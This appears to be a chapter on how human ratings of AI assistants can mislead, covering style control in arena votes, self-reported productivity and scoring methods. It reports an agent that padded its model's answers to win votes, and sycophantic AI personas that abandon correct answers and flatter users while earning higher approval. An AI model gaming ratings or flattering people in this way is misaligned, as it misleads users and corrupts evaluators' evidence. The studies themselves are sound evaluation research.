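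Hosking and colleagues' own error figures are rough, because the 300 examples they checked were spread over five versions of the instructions. The percentages are consistent with about 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis and acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. The instructions also changed more than tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and chatbots refused 24 per cent of requests when told to be cautious, compared with 3.5 per cent normally. The firmest result is that crowd workers reported fewer errors in assertive answers, although the researchers found no sign that those answers were more accurate.

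The developer of the paperwork assistant could run a more controlled version by editing letters by hand. Each letter would have four versions, combining a right or wrong deadline with a confident or cautious tone. Suppose a wrong deadline lowers accuracy labels by 1.6 points in cautious letters and by 0.6 in confident ones. Since the facts are the same in both tones, the difference would show that the confident tone made the error harder for annotators to notice.

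### Good and bad impressions that spread

Annotators who dislike one thing about an answer may mark it down for everything else. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a paper on automated essay scoring, lists this halo effect among the classical, extensively documented effects in human essay rating. The effect makes separate scores for each quality less useful. If a warm tone raises accuracy labels, a developer looking at the scores won't see that the friendliest version of its system gets the most deadlines wrong.

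A correlation between two criteria doesn't prove a halo effect, because good answers are often good in several ways. In a better test, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an answer that the same chatbot had written for a different request. Such an answer deserves a low rating for relevance, but the mismatch doesn't make its statements false or contradictory. Annotators had instructions to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request.

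Annotators rated the mismatched answer below the other answer more than 97 per cent of the time, so they were paying attention. They correctly left its marks for repetition, refusal and formatting unchanged, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in it. Some of these reports may have been reasonable, since a summary of an article the reader can't see looks unsupported. The increase in reported contradictions is harder to excuse, because annotators only had to check whether the answer contradicted itself.

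The chatbots in these experiments are now years old, so their error rates no longer matter much. Later studies with more votes and newer models have confirmed that people's ratings vary with an answer's presentation, but they have made it less clear how much of this is a mistake by the raters.

### Length and formatting in RSI Arena

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each spend up to six days training the same basic language model into an assistant. Visitors to an AI conference and to a website then asked questions, read answers from two unnamed models and voted. Some pairs included an off-topic answer to check voters' attention, and voters passed 100 of the 102 checks.

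These attentive voters still tended to choose the longer answer, which won 72 per cent of the 999 votes that picked a winner between answers of different lengths. It won 57 per cent of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81 per cent when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Across the ten models, a model's median answer length had a rank correlation of 0.78 with its rating. With only ten models, that is a rough estimate, but a correlation above about 0.65 is unlikely to arise by chance.

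The researchers then applied style control, a regression that estimates the models' ratings and the effect of style together. In simplified form,

log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + effect of their differences in style

The style differences were in length and in the numbers of headers, list items and pieces of bold text. The adjusted rating estimates a model's strength with those differences set to zero. Under style control, the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten models fell from 365 points to 208. On this rating scale, the top model's expected share of votes against the bottom one fell from about 89 per cent to about 77 per cent.

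NVIDIA, which made the base model, had also trained its own assistant from it. That assistant led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 to 1,161, but with style control the two were level, at 1,094 and 1,095. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 91 points but still came last. Its median answer was only 61 tokens (words or parts of words), and a fifth of its answers were shorter than 150 characters.

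The 157 points by which the gap narrowed may partly reflect real differences in quality, since a one-line answer to a question about an insurance claim may deserve to lose. Median length still had a correlation of 0.72 with the adjusted ratings. Either the adjustment didn't remove all of the preference for length, or the models that wrote more were also better in other ways.

In a second round, Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes on its own model and three more days of training, which let the agents optimize for votes. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and encouraged its model to write more. The DeepSeek-trained model's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. The model gained 172 points relative to NVIDIA's assistant, even with style control, but its scores on standard capability tests hardly improved. Its new answers may have been more complete, more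 padded or both. Another model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length, so length does not explain every gain.

The estimated effects of individual features were unstable. The coefficient for length rose from 0.17 in the first round to 0.39 in the second, while the coefficient for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. Longer answers usually contain more lists and bold text, which makes it difficult to separate their effects in a regression.

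The same problem appears in a much larger set of votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare chatbots. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 27 per cent higher odds of winning when the researchers controlled for no other feature of presentation. The increase fell to 19 per cent when they controlled for other formatting, and to 11 per cent when they also controlled for length and language.

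### What style control removes

Style control is meant to make ratings a better measure of substance by removing the effects of length and formatting. Anyone can make an assistant write more and add bold text, so ratings that rise with those habits will also rise with padding. However, the regression can't distinguish padding from a paragraph that the user needed.

Suppose a plain answer to a question about a refused claim gets an average label of 3.0. Adding 100 words of padding raises the average by 0.2, because annotators slightly favor length. Adding 100 words about the right to appeal raises it by 1.0, 0.2 for length and 0.8 for the information. If padded and informative answers are equally common, longer answers score 0.6 higher on average than plain ones, and a simple adjustment for length subtracts 0.6 from both kinds.

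| Answer | Original label | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for length at equal completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| With padding | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| With the right to appeal | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The simple adjustment removes half of the credit for the useful information and penalizes padding too much. The adjustment in the last column avoids both errors by including completeness in the regression, for example as a count of the facts the user needed. The effect of length is then 0.2, and the adjustment subtracts only that amount. This works if completeness can be measured well, which requires protecting that measure from halo effects too.

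Some evidence from automated grading suggests that longer answers can score higher because they are more complete. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six AI judges scored answers against a list of criteria. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But two groups of writers had almost equal average scores (0.868 and 0.875), even though one group's answers were more than twice as long as the other's. The judges seem to have rewarded the points an answer covered. People rating without such a list might still reward length itself.

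If style control mainly removed bias, we might expect adjusted ratings to agree better with independent tests of what models can do. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this on Compar:IA. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. The ranking's correlation with a broad index of capability was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven capability tests, though the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

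This result counts against the claim that style control reveals capability, but it doesn't show that style control is useless. A model can solve hard problems and still explain a tax form badly. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings because they can't tell from the votes whether good formatting sways people or is part of a good answer. Only an experiment that changes the presentation but not the content could settle that.

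After such an experiment, the developer would still have to decide which construct it wants to measure. If it wants to measure factual accuracy, it should remove any effect of bold text and length. If "helpful" means actionable, then numbered steps and a deadline in bold may help make a letter helpful, and the developer should control only for padding. If it wants to know what users prefer, it should leave the votes unadjusted and describe the result as a measure of preference.

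The right choice can also depend on the task. On Compar:IA, code blocks were associated with higher odds of winning for coding questions but lower odds for writing tasks. The researchers sorted the tasks by keyword, a method they had not validated. An adjustment averaged across tasks would remove credit for useful layout in one kind of task because people dislike it in another. The developer should decide which features belong to the construct before seeing which version of the assistant the adjustment favors.

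### What users expect before they start

Ratings can also depend on things outside the answer. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people in the United States work with one of six language models, three GPT and three Claude, ranging from weaker to stronger within each family. Each participant read a page that introduced a model by name, with its release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of the participants, the page described the model they used (Matched). Another third read about a better model from the same family (Oversold), and the rest read about a worse one from the same family (Undersold).

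Participants filled in questionnaires on the model's usefulness and ease of use, adapted from UTAUT, and on its intelligence, adapted from Godspeed. They then used the model to imitate a target picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms, and filled in the questionnaires again. The average ratings before use were:

| Measure | Oversold | Matched | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
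| Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Intelligence (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |

The gap between Oversold and Undersold participants was about 0.4 standard deviations for usefulness and 0.7 for intelligence. Most of the intelligence gap came from underselling, since Oversold and Matched participants gave similar ratings. However, according to the paper's account of the procedure, participants completed the first questionnaires before they saw the page describing the model. If so, the description could not have caused these differences. The rest of the paper treats the ratings as coming after the description, which is more plausible because a gap this large in perceived intelligence would rarely arise by chance.

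After the three tasks, Undersold participants' ratings had risen and Oversold participants' had fallen, so the gap narrowed, but Morabito and colleagues report that it did not close. If that is right, the result is striking, because Oversold participants were using weaker models on average, since no one can oversell the strongest model or undersell the weakest. However, the size of the remaining gap is unclear, because the paper gives neither the groups' average ratings after use nor a statistical test of the gap.

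The descriptions also changed how people worked, mainly on the acronyms. Participants whose description oversold the model sent more and shorter messages, and their final acronyms were closer to the model's own wording. The descriptions had no detectable effect on the quality of people's work, though stronger models did improve it.

The researchers then looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings. The table gives standardized coefficients, which in this analysis are the same as correlations.

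| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the participant's work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Growth in confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Neither coefficient for quality was statistically significant, but all the others were. Morabito and colleagues conclude that user ratings measure how expectations are managed at least as much as they measure the model.

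That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. People who think more highly of a model after using it will naturally say that it exceeded their expectations, so those two measures overlap. The confidence and usefulness questions overlap too, because one confidence question asks whether participants succeeded at the task "using the chatbot", which is close to asking whether the chatbot was useful. Someone who enjoyed the session could also answer all the questions generously.

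The quality scores, by contrast, came from GPT-5, which was also one of the six models. Its scores had an average correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another about as weakly. For work done with GPT models, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant. If the quality scores had a reliability of 0.30, for example, correcting for this unreliability would raise the correlation of 0.11 to about 0.20. The scores weren't pure noise, since they distinguished stronger models from weaker ones.

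The sample is also too small to rule out a modest relationship. With 162 people, the 95 per cent interval around the correlation of 0.11 runs from about −0.05 to 0.26. Each of the three groups had 54 people, but each combination of real and described model had only nine, so the study provides little evidence about particular models.

The researchers did not correct their p-values for the number of tests. They argue that finding the same pattern on both questionnaires guards against false positives, but the same people filled in both at the same time, so the second is not an independent check. The main coefficients for confidence and expectations and the difference in perceived intelligence before use (p = 0.0009) would remain significant after any ordinary correction. The difference in usefulness (p = 0.029) would not remain significant after a simple correction for the six comparisons of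 ratings before use.

The study gives good evidence that a description can shift first impressions, and some evidence that the shift lasts beyond an hour or so of use. It doesn't establish that people ignore how well a model performs. Still, when the developer compares two versions of the paperwork assistant, it should hide which one is new, since this takes little effort. If users already know which product they have, the developer can ask what they expect before the first session and report their answers alongside the later ratings.

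## Checking ratings against behaviour and results

Hiding which version of the paperwork assistant is new removes one influence on users' ratings, but it doesn't show whether a user who reports saving ten minutes saved any time. To check that, the developer needs to compare the rating with a criterion, which is an outcome measured separately from the rating.

Some ratings don't need to be checked against behaviour or results. A user who says she is satisfied is satisfied, even if a log shows that she spent an hour on a simple letter. But a user's report that she saved time can be wrong. Before looking for evidence, the developer should therefore decide whether it is claiming that users are satisfied or that the system saves them time.

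### Time saved, believed and measured

The best-known test of such reports comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers, who listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers estimated

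change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

and adjusted for how difficult the programmers had expected each task to be.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

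A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the programmers believed it took 80. The 95 per cent interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 per cent, so the true slowdown may have been very small. Even a 2 per cent slowdown, though, is 22 points away from the 20 per cent reduction in time that the programmers believed they had achieved. The study is therefore better evidence about people's perceptions than about the tools, which are now long out of date.

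The "measured" times were also self-reported by the programmers, though most also recorded their screens. The study therefore compares their reports of how long each task took, which they could remember or note down, with their estimates of how much longer it would have taken without AI, which they had to imagine. Users who are asked how many minutes the assistant saved them have to make the second, harder judgement. The developer would get better evidence by recording when users start and finish each task, and by withholding the assistant from some users at random.

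Even then, the result depends on the analysis. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the same 246 tasks and found a slowdown of 19 or 24 per cent, depending on which quantity he estimated, and 34 per cent if he did not correct for a chance imbalance. AI could have helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 per cent of the tasks, and the range is this wide because nobody did the same task both with and without AI.

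### What happened when METR tried again

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first experiment took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (95 per cent interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The estimate for the 47 new recruits was 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). For the returning group, a belief that AI saved them 20 per cent of their time would have been plausible, although the same belief had been badly wrong a few months earlier.

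METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. The missing people and tasks are probably the ones AI helped most, so the true time saving was probably larger. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

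Self-reported gains were much larger by early 2026. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, which would mean 67 per cent less time per task. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording of the question. People can give both answers sincerely. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even if the dashboard matters little to the project.

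The survey covered different people, using later tools on work they chose themselves, so the gap between 67 per cent and the experiment's 4 or 18 per cent does not measure exaggeration. But there are other reasons to doubt the survey's answers. Two questions that should have produced equivalent answers did not. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 result. If so, they may have corrected a common error or overcorrected for it.

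These doubts matter when a company uses survey answers to judge risk. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's survey of its model's users provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

A newer design avoids asking anyone to work without AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This is the benefit of one model over another on a single task, not the benefit of having AI at all. A developer comparing two versions of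 a paperwork assistant needs this kind of comparison, and could use a standard refused claim as the task.

### Why people misjudge the time they save

People may be mistaking saved effort for saved time. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted that simple tasks would take 99 seconds without AI and 43.3 seconds with it. The tasks actually took 93.7 and 86.2 seconds, so the predictions were about right for unaided work but only about half the actual time with AI. The time saved was too small to rule out chance. AI did reduce the effort people reported, though by less than they had predicted. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) suggests that a task can take a long time and still feel effortless. The developer should therefore ask about effort in a separate question. Otherwise, users who found a letter easier to write may report the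 saved effort as saved time.

A bias that affects everyone equally leaves the order of users intact, but self-reports can also fail to track differences between users. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 252 physicians who used AI to write clinical notes. Of these, 86.5 per cent thought they were spending less time on documentation, but these perceptions had no overall association with the measured changes. Heavier use of the tool was associated with modest time savings, so there was a change to notice. The question may have been too crude to detect it, since nearly everyone gave the same answer. Asking physicians to estimate the change in minutes would have been a fairer test.

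Other research on programming shows a similar gap between perceived and measured gains. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study used about five. Findings based on opinion were largely positive, while objective and statistically tested findings included substantially more neutral and negative results. In another review, *Vibe Coding* (2026), the highest gains came from users and vendors and were about 70 percentage points above the lowest, which came from independent measurement.

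Neither review shows how much people exaggerate, because the perceived and objective results mostly come from different studies of different work. In May 2026, METR knew of only one study, its own from 2025, that had collected both from the same people on the same measure.

### Objective measures can miss the point too

*Vibe Coding* also lists an organization whose staff reported a 50 per cent gain while the code changes they completed per day rose by 67 per cent. The count is more objective than the staff's opinion but not necessarily more accurate. As Becker and colleagues point out, programmers can split the same work into more pieces, or write longer code that does nothing extra.

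Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI tools raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output. When firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. So a programmer who says coding has become faster and a manager who sees little more finished software could both be right. Similarly, in one study of an AI note-taking tool, doctors spent about 46 seconds less on documentation per patient but more time on records after hours.

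Lijo argues that time saved means little without a count of the errors that get through, and he combines the two in a break-even cost per error. If the paperwork assistant saves ten minutes a letter but lets through one extra wrong deadline in every 50 letters, it saves 500 minutes, or about eight hours, for each extra error. It is worth using only if a wrong deadline harms the user less than losing those eight hours would, and a missed appeal could easily be worse.

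### Flattery and approval

A user who asks whether she should apologize for shouting at her landlord may give the highest rating to an answer that says she had every right to shout. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on the effects of such answers. In one, 804 people read about a dispute in which online commenters had judged one person to be in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that either endorsed that person's conduct or didn't, and answered questions as if they were that person. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI. The table shows the effect of sycophancy on ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

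| Rating | Someone else's dispute | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the AI's answers | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers assigned the AI at random, so the higher approval and the lower willingness to make amends can both be attributed to sycophancy. An evaluator who had only the quality ratings would have picked the sycophantic AI, even though it left people less willing to make amends.

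Whether that is a worse outcome depends on who was at fault. In the first experiment, outsiders had judged this, but participants only imagined themselves in the dispute. The second used participants' real conflicts, but the researchers deliberately steered them towards ambiguous ones, so some participants may have owed nobody an apology. Both experiments also measured intentions to apologize, which people don't always act on.

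*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI. Those with the sycophantic AI found the conversations more helpful and felt better understood than those with the neutral one. But they rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a small difference (0.20 standard deviations). They spent no less time with other people. Because the comparison is with neutral AI, it doesn't show whether the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

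People can tell comfort from information when asked about each separately. In another of the team's experiments, 391 people rated the support they had received from a sycophantic or neutral AI. The sycophantic AI scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognizing their strengths, but scores for practical advice and new perspectives did not detectably differ. A single question about quality would have combined these different kinds of support.

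### Four versions of one assistant

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared approval with accuracy more directly. The researchers instructed GPT-5.4-mini to adopt three personas: an objective one that put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. A baseline version had no such instructions. All four did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions. A simulated user then repeatedly pushed each persona towards wrong answers. Separately, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas and rated it on five-point scales.

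| Persona | Correct after pressure | Respect, relative to objective | Satisfaction, relative to objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants also trusted the objective persona about half a point less than the baseline. The strongly sycophantic persona gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure, but participants did not rate it significantly differently from the baseline.

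The ratings don't show that people prefer inaccurate assistants, because the policy questions had no correct answers and participants never saw a persona abandon a fact. The instructions also changed the personas' warmth along with their readiness to agree, so participants may have disliked the objective persona's manner. An experiment on the paperwork assistant could separate the effects of warmth and agreement by having a warm and a cool version each hold firm or give way when a user insists on the wrong deadline.

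In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the personas. Although the objective persona had lost approval, its users did not produce measurably better emails than the baseline's, at least on this task. Their emails scored 0.03 points higher on a scale from 0 to 5, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.18. An AI model graded the emails, and the task may have been too easy for better feedback to matter.

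### Trusting advice and following it

Developers often care about trust because they expect it to affect whether people act on an assistant's advice. But a trust questionnaire measures an attitude rather than behaviour, and acting on advice helps only when the advice is right. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who talked to a sycophantic AI reported stronger intentions to follow its advice, although it had no detectable advantage in informational support. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment in which sycophantic help kept novices from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task.

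To test whether trust scores track sensible reliance, the developer could have users answer yes-or-no questions about their insurance, see the assistant's advice and then give a final answer. It would plant wrong advice in a fifth of the questions. Three users might produce these results:

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Follows correct advice | 95% | 95% | 40% |
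| Follows wrong advice | 90% | 20% | 35% |
| Follows advice overall | 94% | 80% | 39% |
| Final answers correct | 78% | 92% | 45% |

Users A and B have the same trust score, but only B notices most of the errors. The developer could not tell from an average trust score whether its users resemble A or B. Yet the questionnaire would seem to have good evidence behind it, because trust correlates with following advice overall in this example. Users may not know which they resemble either, given the earlier finding that people felt a partly random program was just as predictable as a consistent one.

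The users' first answers matter because someone who would have said "yes" anyway hasn't relied on the advice. Even a careful test like this measures reliance rather than trust. A user in a hurry may follow advice she doubts, and a trusting user may still check a letter about her home. The questionnaire is the relevant evidence that users feel confident, but to claim that they use the assistant safely, the developer has to count how often they follow wrong advice.

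### Votes, clicks and return visits

An alternative to questionnaires is to judge an assistant by what people do with it. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked the answers to each question by votes, sorted them into four levels of engagement, and then asked language models to write answers aimed at each level.

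In answers meant to get more engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Among the real answers, engagement was more closely associated with emotional appeal and memorable expression, and had a weak negative association with explicit reasoning. A predictor trained on the models' answers picked the most popular of four real answers 24 to 26 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

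AI models are poor judges of which answers attract votes, but that doesn't show that votes measure quality well. Votes are also ratings, given by whoever happened to read the answer and chose to vote. Ranking answers within a question controls for how many people saw the question, but early answers and those by well-known writers may still collect more votes. A dull but thoroughly reasoned explanation of how to appeal against a refused claim might attract few votes and still be exactly what the user needs.

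Return visits are closer to ordinary use but have a similar problem. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the AI that flattered them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt understood or found it easy to talk to. If a developer checked its ratings against return visits, the two would agree, because flattery raises both. For a paperwork assistant, return visits are ambiguous even without flattery. A user might return because her first letter worked or because it failed, and she might stay away because the insurer has paid.

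### Choosing a criterion

The developer can start by writing down its claim and asking what would prove it wrong.

| Claim | Suitable criterion | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Users are satisfied | None beyond their own answers | Polite or careless answers |
| The assistant saves time | Time from opening a task to finishing it, with and without the assistant | Corrections weeks later |
| Its deadlines are right | An expert's check against the policy | Whether users understood them |
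| Users rely on it sensibly | Their use of planted right and wrong advice | Less caution outside a test |
| It helps people win appeals | Appeals won by users who got the assistant at random | Benefits to people who lose |

The outcome should match the claim as closely as the developer's resources allow, and it needs the same scrutiny as the rating. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against outcomes that are easy to score but don't measure the ability of interest. It also recommends keeping the model version fixed during a trial and checking whether people in the control group are using AI anyway. For new causal claims, it sets a threshold of p = 0.005. The 2025 slowdown would not meet that threshold, because its 95 per cent interval only just excludes zero.

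How the developer should compare the rating with the criterion depends on how it plans to use the rating. Suppose the old version saves 8 minutes and the new one saves 5, and users overstate each saving by 10 minutes. The reported savings of 18 and 15 minutes are too inaccurate to advertise, but they rank the versions correctly. If the new version is also friendlier, and this leads users to add another 4 minutes, its reported saving rises to 19 minutes and the worse version ranks first. The developer should check ratings against measured time savings for both versions, because a correction based on the old one may not hold for the new one.

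### When the rating and the criterion disagree

A weak correlation may mean only that one of the measures is noisy, so the developer should estimate the reliability of both before drawing conclusions. The developer should also check that both measures cover the same work. A user who reports "ten minutes saved" may be referring to drafting, while the log includes the half-hour she spent looking for her policy number.

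If the rating and the criterion still disagree after those checks, a claim about the outcome should rest on the criterion. The developer can still publish the rating under a more accurate description, such as "users feel that the assistant saves them time". That feeling has some value of its own, since less effort is a benefit even when the task takes just as long.

Low ratings for an accurate assistant also deserve attention, because people who find it disrespectful may stop using it and lose the benefit of its correct deadlines. The developer could soften the tone without changing the facts, then measure ratings and missed deadlines again. But if more users miss their deadlines with the new version, the developer should not release it, even if its ratings are higher.

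## Turning one kind of judgement into a score

The developer has to combine thousands of judgements into a score before it can compare ratings with missed deadlines. Two reasonable ways of scoring the same labels can rank different versions of the assistant first.

### Averages and unequal steps

An average of 1-to-5 labels treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 2 to 3. Annotators may not see it that way. If they save a 5 for exceptional letters, the last step is larger than the others. Suppose each version of the assistant gets 100 labels:

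| Version | 2s | 3s | 4s | 5s | Average | Average if a 5 counts as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| New | 30 | 0 | 20 | 50 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The old version has the higher average if the steps between labels are equal, but the new version does if the last step is twice as large as the others. The order of the labels doesn't determine which version is better, because the new one gets both more 5s and more 2s. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, therefore recommend comparing whole distributions before averages. If, at every point on the scale, one version's share of labels at or below that point is no larger than the other's, its average is at least as high whatever the step sizes. In the paper's made-up survey, students report sadness more often than Marines on average, but more Marines than students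 answer "always".

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) show in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that averages can mislead even when the steps between labels are equal. Suppose an annotator privately values letters on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds each value up to get a label. Two letters worth 3.9 each get a 4, while letters worth 3.1 and 4.1 get a 4 and a 5. The second pair has the higher average label (4.5 against 4.0) but the lower average value (3.6 against 3.9). Such reversals can happen only when the true averages are less than a point apart, as they often are for competing systems.

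Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also had people judge stories written by GPT-3 models of different sizes. They expected five preferences, mostly for larger models over smaller ones, but averages of five-point ratings recovered only two. All five appeared when annotators saw samples from two systems and estimated how likely they were to prefer one to the other. This method changed both the question and the way answers were combined, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the averaging did.

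Ordinal regression avoids assigning distances to the steps. It assumes that an annotator has a continuous impression of each letter and gives a higher label whenever the impression passes the next cutpoint. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, explain how labels locate the cutpoints. If impressions follow a standard normal distribution and 10 per cent of labels are 1s, the first cutpoint is −1.28, because 10 per cent of the distribution lies below that value. If another 15 per cent are 2s, the second cutpoint is −0.67, which has 25 per cent below it. (In practice, software estimates the cutpoints and the difference between versions together.)

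If a new version shifts everyone's impressions upwards, its average label rises, and averaging the labels favours the same version as fitting an ordinal model. The two methods can disagree when impressions of one version are more spread out, although the developer then needs an ordinal model that lets the spread differ between versions. They can also disagree about the size of an improvement when labels cluster at the top of the scale. For example, the same improvement of half a standard deviation might raise the share of 5s from 84 to 93 per cent for easy letters and from 50 to 69 per cent for hard ones. A developer comparing the raw labels would conclude that hard letters improved about twice as much.

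Ordinal models may also detect small differences better. *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) simulated comparisons of two text-generating systems. An ordinal model with 50 texts per system detected differences about as often as a linear model with 100. But the simulated labels came from an ordinal model, which favored that method. Every simulation also included a real difference, so the results don't show how often either method finds a difference that doesn't exist. The choice of model matters less when few ratings are at either end of the scale. For that reason, *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) expected similar results when it reran its linear analyses of viewers' ratings as ordinal ones.

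Most researchers still assume equal steps between ratings, perhaps without knowing it. Syiem and Velloso checked 94 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction and found that 319 of 527 tests on ordinal data made this assumption. These included 61 Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which many people consider safe for ordinal data, although they subtract one rating from another before ranking the differences. Researchers largely agree that answers to a single question need ordinal methods, but they still dispute whether averages over several questions do.

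### Correcting for strict annotators

Annotators also differ in how generously they use a scale. The simplest correction turns each rating into a z-score:

z = (rating − the annotator's average rating) / standard deviation of that annotator's ratings

*ELQA* (2022), a study of questions and answers about English, used this correction. If an annotator's labels average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a 5 she gives to a letter becomes a z-score of 1. A 4 from a stricter annotator, whose labels average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, becomes the same z-score.

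Standardizing can also erase real differences between the letters that annotators saw. If the first annotator got most of her letters from the better version, her high average was correct, and subtracting it removes part of that version's lead. A single terrible version can also distort the scores, because it lowers the average and widens the spread of each annotator's ratings, which changes the z-scores of everything else they rated. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) found in simulations that unusually good or bad translation systems could change the ranking of the others. The developer can reduce both problems by having each annotator label a similar random mix of letters from every version.

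The many-facet Rasch model estimates the quality of the letters and the severity of the annotators together:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − difficulty of the criterion − severity − threshold for label k

P(k) is the probability that an annotator gives the letter label k. Suppose a letter's quality exceeds the sum of the difficulty and the threshold for a 5 by 0.5. An annotator with a severity of 0 then has odds of e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1, of choosing a 5 over a 4. When she gives one of those two labels, she chooses the 5 in 62 per cent of cases. An annotator with a severity of 1 does so in 38 per cent.

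The model works only if annotators' assignments overlap. If one group labels only tax letters and another only insurance letters, low labels for the tax letters could mean that the letters are bad or that the annotators are strict.

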